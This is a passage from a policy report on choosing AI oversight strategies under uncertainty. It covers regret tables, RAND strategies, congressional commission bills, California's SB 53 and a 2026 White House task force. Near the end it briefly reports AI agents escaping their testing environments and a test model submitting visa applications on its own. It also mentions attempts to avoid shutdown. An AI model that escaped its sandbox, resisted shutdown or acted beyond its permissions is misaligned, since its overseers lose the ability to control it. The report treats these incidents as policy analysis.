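Letting the agency adjust its existing plan to changing conditions eliminated 72 percent of the high-cost outcomes. A revised plan eliminated more than 80 percent. It expanded groundwater storage and recycling sooner, and added conservation and stormwater capture only if the agency saw shortages coming.

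By the end, the agency's managers could ask whether one dangerous combination of conditions was likely enough to justify the cost of guarding against it, and they no longer needed a forecast of the whole climate.

The percentages are shares of simulated futures, not probabilities, because the analysts chose which futures to simulate. They also come from a model and don't show how the agency coped with later droughts. Hydrologists have reasonably good models of how rainfall affects a water supply, but nobody has a comparable model of how a licensing law affects the chance of an AI disaster, so the third step depends on judgment for AI oversight.

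### An invented example

This table uses invented payoffs to compare three of the oversight strategies in three futures. Higher payoffs are better, and regret is in brackets. A strategy's regret in a given future is how much less it yields than the best strategy for that future.

| Strategy | Slow progress | Fast and manageable | Fast and severe | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | 10 (0) | 6 (1) | −20 (23) | 23 |
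| Audited statute | 7 (3) | 7 (0) | −5 (8) | 8 |
| Licensing | 1 (9) | 4 (3) | 3 (0) | 9 |

In the severe future, for example, licensing scores highest, at 3. Voluntary review scores −20, so a government that had chosen it would have a regret of 23 points.

The statute's maximum regret is the smallest, slightly below licensing's. A government that wanted to limit how far its choice could fall short of the best available strategy would pick the statute. One that compared only the strategies' worst results would pick licensing, which never scores below 1. Neither rule requires knowing the odds, but they lead to different choices, so a government also has to decide which kind of failure it most wants to avoid.

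Odds can still be useful if analysts work backward from them. Suppose everyone accepts a 20 percent chance of the fast and manageable future but argues about the severe one. If *p* is the chance of the severe future, the slow one has a chance of 0.8 − *p*. The expected values are:

- Voluntary review: 10(0.8 − *p*) + 6(0.2) − 20*p* = 9.2 − 30*p*
- Audited statute: 7(0.8 − *p*) + 7(0.2) − 5*p* = 7 − 12*p*
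- Licensing: 1(0.8 − *p*) + 4(0.2) + 3*p* = 1.6 + 2*p*

Voluntary review has the highest expected value if *p* is below about 12 percent, the statute does if *p* is between about 12 and about 39 percent, and licensing does if *p* is higher.

A disagreement about the odds affects the choice only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of one of these thresholds. An official who puts the chance at 15 percent and one who puts it at 35 percent should both choose the statute, so they can stop arguing about the number. Officials at 10 and 15 percent nearly agree on the odds but should choose differently. On the divided panel, the optimists at 5 percent would want voluntary review and the pessimists at 45 percent would want licensing. Averaging their estimates to 25 percent would lead the panel to choose the statute, which neither half prefers.

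The fifth step, revising the strategies, can help more than any of these rules. Suppose the statute also gave an official an emergency power to suspend a dangerous model. If this power lowered the statute's score by one point in each of the two milder futures and raised it from −5 to 1 in the severe one, the statute's maximum regret would fall from 8 to 4. The revised statute would also have the highest expected value at probabilities from about 13 to about 63 percent, a much wider range than before. People who disagreed strongly about the odds could then support the same bill, if they believed the power would work that well.

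### Who sets the payoffs

Somebody has to choose the numbers in such a table, and small changes can reverse the result. If the statute scored −7 in the severe future instead of −5, its maximum regret would be 10 and licensing would win. A company that disliked licensing could make it look worse by lowering its score for slow progress. Nobody knows the right numbers, so either change would be hard to spot and wouldn't require anyone to lie.

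The ranking also depends on which strategies are on the list. Suppose the government adds deliberate slowing, with payoffs of −5, −2 and 6. Slowing loses because its maximum regret is 15, but it raises the best available payoff in the severe future from 3 to 6. That raises the statute's maximum regret to 11 and leaves licensing's at 9, so licensing now beats the statute although neither has changed. An official who favors licensing could therefore help it by adding a harsher option that nobody intends to adopt.

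A single payoff also combines things that people value differently, such as lives, company profits and the American lead over China. Someone who thinks the severe future could mean human extinction would find −20 far too mild. With a payoff of −2,000, voluntary review would have the highest expected value only if the chance of the severe future were below about 0.1 percent. The payoff would then largely determine the choice of strategy, almost regardless of the odds.

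A sensible precaution is to have the supporters of each strategy fill in the whole table separately and to publish every version. Readers could then see whether they disagree about the odds, the payoffs or both. A minister should know if licensing wins only in its supporters' version.

### RAND's comparisons of national strategies

RAND researchers have also compared strategies for AI itself, mostly for whole countries and not just for overseeing companies. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, gave an example of two plans that each reduce one danger but could worsen another. Some people want a government program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. That could protect the American lead, but it might provoke China into a race.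 Others want a moratorium until developers are certain they can control such systems. This would reduce the danger of an AI escaping control, but China or another country might race ahead and turn the technology into a weapon.

Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compared six archetypal strategies, which are simplified plans. They thought the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covered useful short- and medium-term steps but that few people were working on a full national strategy. According to a summary in Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, each plan puts a different goal first:

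- leading the world in AI technology
- spreading AI quickly through the American economy
- making the United States the hub of global AI networks
- keeping AI safe at home
- sharing the benefits among Americans
- sharing the benefits with the rest of the world

ChatGPT wrote that summary, so the labels may not match RAND's exactly. If they are roughly right, the six plans differ mainly in their goals, so scoring them in many futures would not produce a winner. A plan to share the benefits, for example, will look poor to someone who scores it on technological leadership. Mazarr and Agachi ended with several "no-regret steps" that could serve as a foundation for a comprehensive strategy, rather than with a winner.

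RAND's next comparison was more explicit about uncertainty. On September 15, 2026, it published a strategy called Freedom of Action, which concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, lists the seven archetypal strategies in the paper. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
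| Coexistence | Dominance | Lead the development of AI and suppress other countries' programs |
| Coexistence | Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China |
| Coexistence | Preparedness | Coordinate informally, through voluntary commitments, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds |
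| Denial | Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and stop foreign programs, destroying them if necessary |
| Denial | Continuity of Society | Build hardened, self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Rely on markets, competition and fast improvement to make AI safe |

The best choice depends on five things that nobody knows:

- how soon AI will become too dangerous to be worth its benefits
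- whether people and advanced AI can live together stably
- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether a government can suppress AI programs at home or abroad

Even if each of the five questions had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations. Deterrence, for example, makes sense only if suppression works. A unilateral strategy such as Dominance makes sense only if a decisive lead is possible. The case for Acceleration is stronger if the danger is far off.

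*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* reaches a similar result with only two unknowns. It compares cooperation, national advantage and a global moratorium according to how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend. Cooperation does best if there is plenty of time and the technical problem is fairly easy. Seeking national advantage becomes more viable if time is short or the problem is moderately hard, particularly when countries seem unlikely to cooperate.

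RAND proposes delaying the choice among the seven strategies and investing in the ability to make it later. Clark describes four kinds of government investment: funding safety research and tools that keep people in control; learning to track frontier AI at home and abroad and to verify international agreements; modernizing the national security agencies; and preparing citizens and officials for a crisis. Matt Chessen argues, in a video described in RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path* (2026), that each strategy relies on unresolved assumptions and that committing too early or too late rules out other options.

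Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on brakes. That is a little unfair, because the June 2026 order set up a voluntary review before release. The review is closer to Preparedness, although it covers only hacking.

Freedom of Action should have to pass the same test as the seven strategies it is meant to replace. It assumes the danger is far enough away for new institutions to be ready in time. Some of what it would provide is also useful only in certain futures. Tools to verify an agreement, for instance, are worth much less if no country will sign one. The strategy's stated purpose includes securing American geopolitical advantage, so it is biased against plans that trade some of that advantage for safety. Project Solarium had a similar problem in 1953, when one team's instructions assumed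 that time could work in the West's favor.

### Five tests for low-regret measures

A government can also look for individual measures that would be worth taking under almost any strategy. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, did this for one particular risk, that AI systems will take over the research that produces better AI systems. Its analysts were not sure that slowing such research would do more good than harm. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore proposed five tests. A measure should:

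- target only development work that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies

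They found 23 measures that passed, in seven areas that include transparency, verification technology and competition with China.

Only the third test is directly about regret, and it covers only the futures in which things go well. The others mostly express views about good policy that many people would share, but the fifth could exclude a licensing agency before anyone had compared it with the alternatives. None of the tests covers whether the measures would be enough if the risk proved real. In the invented table, a measure worth half a point in every future would pass easily, but adding it to voluntary review would still leave a score of −19.5 in the severe future.

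Incident reporting is a good example of a low-regret measure. As Fist and colleagues explain, the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from such internal use. If those risks never appear, companies will have wasted some staff time. But the July version of the bill would also have stopped states from adding their own reporting duties, a provision that a government could easily regret.

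People also apply the label "robust" to measures they already wanted for other reasons. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* lists policies meant to work whichever AI future unfolds, including a unified European capital market and less fragmented rules for companies. These may be excellent ideas, but almost anything that helps an economy will look robust, and such measures would not help a government choose between licensing and voluntary review.

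CFG also proposes hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, which is more useful for oversight. Voluntary review, an audited statute and licensing all depend on officials who can judge a test result, and existing agencies would need such officials to investigate a complaint about a frontier model. The experts would still be useful if AI progress slowed, because governments also buy AI systems.

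### Options that expire

A government that delays a decision on licensing to keep its options open is choosing voluntary review for the time being, because the existing policy stays in force, and it bears the risks of that policy. If the severe future arrives during the delay, the result is the same as if the government had rejected licensing outright.

Some options also disappear while governments wait. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can copy them, and a later licensing law cannot get the copies back. Fist and colleagues warn that their preferred way of pacing AI research will be impossible to carry out without preparation now. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) argues more broadly that the wait-and-see approach to AI has failed to make society more resilient to shocks, much as doing nothing about social media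 failed earlier.

Committing early has similar drawbacks, though. A new agency hires staff, and the companies it supervises may come to depend on rules that keep competitors out. If Congress preempts state laws, the states may lose the officials who know how to enforce them. So the objection applies most strongly to waiting without preparing, and much less to RAND's plan, which involves heavy spending in the meantime.

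Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, tried to make waiting less dangerous. They thought countries might race recklessly toward AGI because they expect whoever reaches it first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their proposal draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It would make the AI ecosystem more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. A country that can withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to rush. Resilience might not be enough, however, if the first country to reach AGI really would gain a permanent advantage.

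The water agency's revised plan was more concrete about waiting. The agency would monitor supply and demand and invest further if it saw a shortage coming. A government that claims to be keeping licensing open could likewise draft the bill, train some examiners and name the event that would send the bill to Congress, such as a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. It should also name the last date on which licensing would still be practical, because without both a trigger and a date, "keeping our options open" may only mean that nobody wants to decide.

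A plan to change strategy when a named event occurs can also fail. Dangerous AI abilities are harder to detect than changes in rainfall, since a company may discover one months before officials do, or only after release. Ministers under pressure may also decide that the event doesn't quite meet the definition they set.

### What a tabletop exercise can add

Scores and triggers depend on how people would behave in a crisis, which a spreadsheet is bad at predicting. In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials, companies or countries and respond to an invented crisis. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the center's "Day After" series, in which someone playing the national security adviser leads participants through a crisis that is also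 a sign of a larger change in AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four runs of a single crisis, in which participants formed a simulated Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council, and had to recommend a response.

In Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game, teams play governments and AI companies. They choose policies and research projects over several rounds and see how the race to build advanced AI develops, with facilitators deciding what their actions achieve. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They found that races between developers were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. They also found that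 teams struggled to reconcile the interests of companies with those of countries, and that AI capabilities could change very quickly.

The finding about quick changes is the weakest, because the game's designers decide how fast technology can advance. The finding about cooperation has a similar problem if the facilitators believe in cooperation and also judge what it achieves. The 43 games therefore provide much less evidence than 43 real crises would. The paper also relies on what the facilitators noticed and remember, and players know that nobody will die if they make a mistake.

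Crisis games can help people find problems they had not thought of, but no number of games can show how likely a crisis is, or that a strategy would work in a real one. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run such games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. Other players can think of those things. For example, someone playing a company's lawyer might refuse a request that the designers of a voluntary scheme had assumed every company would accept.

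An organizer comparing oversight strategies would have to use the same crisis each time and change only the law in force. One group might work under voluntary review and another under licensing. But with only one group per strategy, a good result might just mean that the group had a better chairman. Several groups would therefore have to play under each law, which takes a lot of senior people's time.

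A single game can still be worthwhile if the aim is to find gaps rather than rank strategies. If the players discover that no official has the power to stop a model's release over a weekend, a lawyer can check that against the statute without knowing how likely the crisis is.

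## AI commissions and expert groups in Congress and California

Few legislators have time for one crisis game, let alone several for each strategy. When American politicians want advice on AI policy, they usually propose a commission, a task force or a group of experts. The table compares six such bodies. Four come from bills that Congress has not passed. The others are a task force of House members and a group that advised California's governor after he vetoed an AI safety bill.

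| Design | Members | Who chooses them | Question | Deadline | Powers | Required response | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission (2023 bill) | 20, half from each party | President and party leaders in Congress | Which binding rules and oversight bodies does AI need? | Three reports within two years of the last appointment | Information from agencies, no subpoenas | None | Lapsed in January 2025 |
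| House AI task force (2024) | 24 House members | House party leaders | How should Congress handle AI's benefits and risks? | None in law; reported December 2024 | None of its own | None | Finished; follow-up bill pending |
| Economy of the Future Commission (2026 bill) | 10 voting, 4 non-voting | Party leaders in Congress | How should Congress respond to AI's economic effects? | 7 and 13 months after enactment | Subpoenas | Four cabinet secretaries must assess the report within 60 days | Pending |
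| Commission on Human Dignity (2026 bill) | 17 | President, party leaders and committee leaders | What ethical limits should guide technology policy? | A report every year until 2032 | Information from agencies, no subpoenas | None | Pending |
| Energy Department testing program (2025 bill) | Department staff | Secretary of energy | How dangerous are advanced models, and who should oversee them? | Plan within 360 days, then yearly updates | Compulsory access to models, with fines | None | Pending |
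| California working group (2024) | Three leaders and a research team | Governor | What principles should guide frontier AI policy? | None in law; reported June 2025 | None | None | Finished; related law in force |

### The 2023 commission and the House task force

Of the four bills, the *National AI Commission Act* dealt most directly with oversight of powerful models. Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced it in June 2023. Lieu argued that members of Congress should be humble about how much they didn't know about AI, according to his office. The commission would have recommended any new government structures that AI needed, and considered whether one of them could oversee powerful general-purpose systems.

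To keep the membership balanced, the bill would have required the president to choose four of his or her eight appointees from lists drawn up by the opposing party's leaders in Congress. It also would have prevented people from any single background, such as industry or computer science, from forming a majority.

It had weaker safeguards against delay. Members had to be appointed within 45 days, but the six months allowed for the first report began only once all 20 were in place, so a leader who disliked the commission could have delayed the report by leaving a seat empty. If an AI company had refused to hand over documents, the commission could only have told the relevant committees and investigators.

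The bill also required the final report to recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework" and directed the commission to build on earlier efforts to sort AI uses by risk, much as the European Union does. A member who preferred voluntary review would have had to argue against these instructions. Congress may reasonably decide on binding rules and ask experts only for the details, but such a commission can compare only some of the available strategies.

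Five Republicans and five Democrats cosponsored the bill. AIP's *National AI Commission Act*, a bill tracker, lists no action after its introduction.

House leaders set up the task force in February 2024 without needing legislation. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lieu led it. Its members came from 20 committees, according to PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026), and their report included nearly two dozen legislative proposals. The report favored an incremental approach, with rules for particular sectors. This was probably the easiest option for the 20 committees to accept, since each could keep control of its own subject.

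In April 2026 Obernolte and Lieu put many of the task force's proposals into the American Leadership in AI Act. The bill covers standards, research, government use of AI, workers, crime and education. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify and promote good safety practices, which is much less strict than licensing. The bill's breadth slows its passage, because several House committees would each have to approve their own sections. For that reason, PYMNTS thought it was mostly a placeholder for the next Congress.

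The Senate had tried a less formal approach in 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and others. The resulting roadmap, published in May 2024, recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI innovation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. The National Security Commission on AI had proposed the same figure in 2021.

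Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access and that the roadmap offered little on guardrails. They also think the secrecy contributed to the failure of later AI bills. That is hard to establish, since Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from negotiations. But the Senate released no full record of the forums, so outsiders cannot tell which options the senators considered and dropped.

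### An economic commission and an ethics panel

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* in the Senate on March 11. Like the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, the proposed commission would include legislators, officials and outside experts. Each of the four party leaders in Congress would appoint one serving legislator, and together they would appoint six outsiders. The bill's text reserves only those four seats for members of Congress, though FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* reported that all ten appointees would be members. The deputy secretaries of education, labor, commerce and the treasury would take part without voting.

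The commission would have $5.25 million and could issue subpoenas, which both co-chairs, one from each party, would sign. Party leaders could not appoint anyone with a personal or financial interest in its work. The commission is the only design in the table that requires a response. The secretaries of the four departments would each have to send Congress an assessment of the final report, though they could reject every recommendation in it.

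However, the bill would exempt the commission from the Federal Advisory Committee Act and the Freedom of Information Act, the two laws outsiders used to make the National Security Commission on AI more open.

The commission would use these powers to study AI's economic effects. Its interim report would estimate how AI will change employment over five and ten years in each industry, using the most detailed official classification, which has about a thousand categories. It would also forecast federal tax revenue. The commission would have about five months after its first meeting to complete this report. The final report would cover education, retraining, unemployment insurance, taxes and competitiveness. Even the section on open-weight models, which anyone can download, is about their usefulness to small businesses and government, not their dangers.

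The bill repeatedly calls for "consensus" recommendations but lets a simple majority of those voting adopt them. Majority leaders would appoint six of the ten voting members, so from January Democratic appointees could outvote the four appointed by Republicans. MeriTalk reported that Obernolte and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced a House version in April with the same two deadlines. Google and IBM support the Senate bill, which is unsurprising because the commission's subject does not include regulating their models.

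In July Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, proposed an ethics panel in the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026). The panel would have 17 members from fields such as philosophy, religion, medicine, law and technology, and would report every year on AI, robotics, biotechnology and related subjects. It would receive $2 million a year and have no power over private companies.

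Experts quoted in States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) gave the bill a mixed reception. Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, supported the panel but wanted AI developers on it, because she thought the discussion would be limited without people who understand the technology. The bill would allow developers to serve but reserve no seats for them. Julian Jonker of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School noted the proposal leaves out job losses, deepfakes and data centers, which he thought were prominent in most people's minds.

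Jonker also worried that the panel could be fairly partisan while one party controlled the whole government. His worry is justified, but it also applies under divided government. The bill splits the 12 congressional appointments evenly between the parties and gives the president another five. If everyone appoints allies, the president's party gets 11 of the 17 seats whichever party controls Congress, and only nine members are needed for a quorum.

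### Testing first and choosing a regulator later

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and use the results to propose permanent oversight. The department would have 90 days to set up the program and another nine months to send Congress a plan. It would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

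The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part in testing and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would make testing compulsory but would not create a licensing system, because a developer that took part could still release a model that had done badly in the tests.

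Collecting evidence before designing a regulator makes sense because comparisons of oversight strategies have so far had so little to draw on. It would also give Congress information that companies now share only voluntarily. But the tests would be classified, so outside researchers would find it hard to check the department's conclusions.

The definitions could also distort the evidence. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so an ordinary software error might be counted with an attempt to avoid shutdown. The program would also have to estimate the likelihood of serious damage to labor markets, and laboratory tests of a single model cannot show this.

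The Energy Department would then write the whole plan. It would have to recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements, and separately develop options for superintelligence that could include nationalization. Nobody would have to make the best case for a self-regulatory organization or for relying on the courts. The department would also judge whether oversight should go to a new agency or stay with an existing one, such as itself, which would give it a larger stake in the outcome than Alexander George would have wanted a custodian to have.

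### California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53

California settled on a law much faster, partly because its governor asked for advice on a bill he had just rejected. That bill, SB 1047, was written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, and passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, but the state's attorney general could have sued them.

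Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued in his veto message that a model's size and cost don't reliably indicate how dangerous it is, since a small specialized model can also do serious harm. He wanted rules based on evidence about what frontier models can do. The same day, he announced that three experts would help the state develop guardrails: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

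Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that summer. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had also invested in her company, World Labs. Newsom did not balance her with one of the bill's best-known supporters, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This is a milder case of the problem with Team B, whose organizers chose members from one side of the dispute.

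The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and issued *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17. The report reviewed research on AI and drew lessons from older industries. Tobacco companies, for example, had kept the public from seeing evidence of harm, which supported the case for disclosure. Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second bill, exactly a year after vetoing the first.

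| The group's advice | What SB 53 requires | What SB 1047 would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, and frontier developers publish a report with each new model | Published safety plans, with sensitive parts removed |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protection mainly for employees who work on serious safety risks | Broader protection, including some contractors |
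| Report serious incidents | A report to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A report within 72 hours |
| Encourage outside evaluation and protect independent researchers | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators; no required audits or new legal protection for researchers | Yearly outside audits |
| Combine computing power with other thresholds, and update them | 10^26 operations, plus over $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties; yearly advice on updates | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs |

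Most of the group's main recommendations therefore reached the law in some form. The law followed the advice on outside evaluation least. In July, Wiener's bill included outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. The revenue threshold also fits the report poorly, because the group had doubts about using general measures of company size.

Not every idea that SB 53 shares with the group's report came from the group. SB 1047 already included disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener had put whistleblower protection into SB 53 by the end of February 2025, before the group published its draft. He added the duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents in July, three weeks after the final report, so the group is more likely to have influenced those. The group probably helped Wiener most by giving him a version of his earlier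 ideas that the governor could accept.

Newsom also had other reasons to sign SB 53. The bill required much less of companies, with no ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and no duty to be able to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed it. In July 2025 the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws, which made Congress less likely to override a new one soon.

The working group refined one strategy and did not compare rival ones. It declined to argue for or against any particular bill. Its report explains how to make disclosure useful and how to choose thresholds, but it does not compare licensing, liability and self-regulation or their costs. The governor had just vetoed a stronger bill, so advice on a lighter one was probably more useful to him than a long comparison. But Californians never got an official account of how much protection they gave up when SB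 53 became law instead of SB 1047.

The California working group had no budget of its own from the legislature and no subpoena power, and nobody was legally required to respond to its recommendations. Yet it had more effect on frontier AI law than the 2023 commission bill or the House task force. Governor Newsom had asked for the group's advice and could veto the next bill, so Wiener had a strong reason to follow that advice. A congressional commission would lack this advantage unless the president wanted its advice.

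### Where the bills stand after the elections

Any federal bill still pending on January 3, 2027, when the new Democratic Congress meets, will have to start again. (Wiener will be among the new House members. His agenda includes independently verified safety standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).)

The Economy of the Future Commission Act looks like the easiest to revive. It has sponsors from both parties in both chambers and would not regulate anyone. Crowell & Moring included it in a survey of priorities for the new Congress. The ethics panel loses an advantage, because Cruz now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which received the bill. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to replace him, has her own framework, with enforceable standards from NIST and independent audits before release, according to the National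 Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*

The Risk Evaluation Act has more obstacles. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to committee in September 2025. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation in September, but the two have written several AI bills together, so the vote may not be on this one.

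Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed a bill requiring testing, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin pointed out. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. An advisory commission is much less likely to provoke a veto, so it may appeal even to legislators who would prefer a law.

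Some senators would prefer a new committee, whose members could question companies under oath. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee in September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). In November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a similar proposal to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader, and one of them, Chris Van Hollen, backed a joint committee of both chambers. Cruz objected that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

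Van Hollen lost to Schumer on December 1, who has not taken a position on the idea. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

Van Hollen also endorsed a proposed rule that would speed up Senate votes on bipartisan bills that committees have approved. IBTimes UK reported that such bills would need a two-thirds majority to pass. That is more than it takes to end a filibuster, so the rule would mainly save time for bills that already have overwhelming support.

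### No requirement to argue rival strategies

None of the four bills would require separate teams to argue for rival oversight strategies before the same decision-maker, and neither the House task force nor the California group worked that way. The ethics bill comes closest in one respect, because its annual reports must include policy options and allow dissents from members. But dissenters usually explain what is wrong with the majority's choice and need not work out an alternative in the same detail. The Risk Evaluation Act also calls for options, but a single department would write them all.

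The most ambitious recent proposal has the same gap. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026), a former adviser to the US secretary of commerce, called for a commission of congressional committee leaders, former officials, companies, public interest groups and independent experts. It would issue its first report within six months. The commission would consider what the federal government should do, what duties AI developers and users should have, how they should share information and which international agreements are most urgent.

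She wants members to explore different views and learn from one another, but she aims for rapid consensus. Her four questions concern parts of a single system, and a commission could answer all of them without deciding between licensing and a self-regulatory organization. She also thinks the debate over whether government needs to act should be over, which would leave little opportunity to test the case for relying on existing agencies.

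Baird's best evidence that a group can work this fast is a private task force on national security. The Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened it in April 2002, and within six months it had a blueprint for sharing intelligence that agencies began to use. But the foundation chose the task force's members itself. A congressional commission can take six months just to appoint members and hire staff, so Baird's deadline would probably have to run from the commission's first meeting.

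## The White House review of 2026: the Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, without waiting for Congress, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing AI. To make that recommendation, the force will have to choose among rival oversight strategies, or at least rule some out. But the work it has announced so far is mostly coordination among agencies and doesn't include a side-by-side comparison of the strategies.

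Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants.

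The force has no statutory authority and no budget, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It can recommend a rule, but an agency would have to issue it under powers that Congress has already granted. However, the force held its first official meeting 11 days after the announcement, far sooner than most congressional commissions do.

The leaders' other jobs, past and present, could interfere with their work on the force. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit research group, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, so a company under investigation that tells the force about an accident is also telling the man investigating it. Michael's department is a customer of AI companies. In May it announced agreements with eight of them to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the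 White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned against California's SB 1047. Clayton is also filling in as national cyber director.

### What the force has done so far

At its first meeting, on October 15, the force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will assess AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* lists two other projects from the White House's account: a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and a committee to coordinate law enforcement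 and consumer protection. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

The force's leaders also warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force has no powers of its own, so any punishment would have to come from an agency such as the FTC or the Justice Department.

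| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the voluntary White House accord |
| October 4 | Trump announces the force |
| October 15 | The force meets officially and adopts its charter |
| November 5 | The Justice Department announces its own task force, to work with Clayton |
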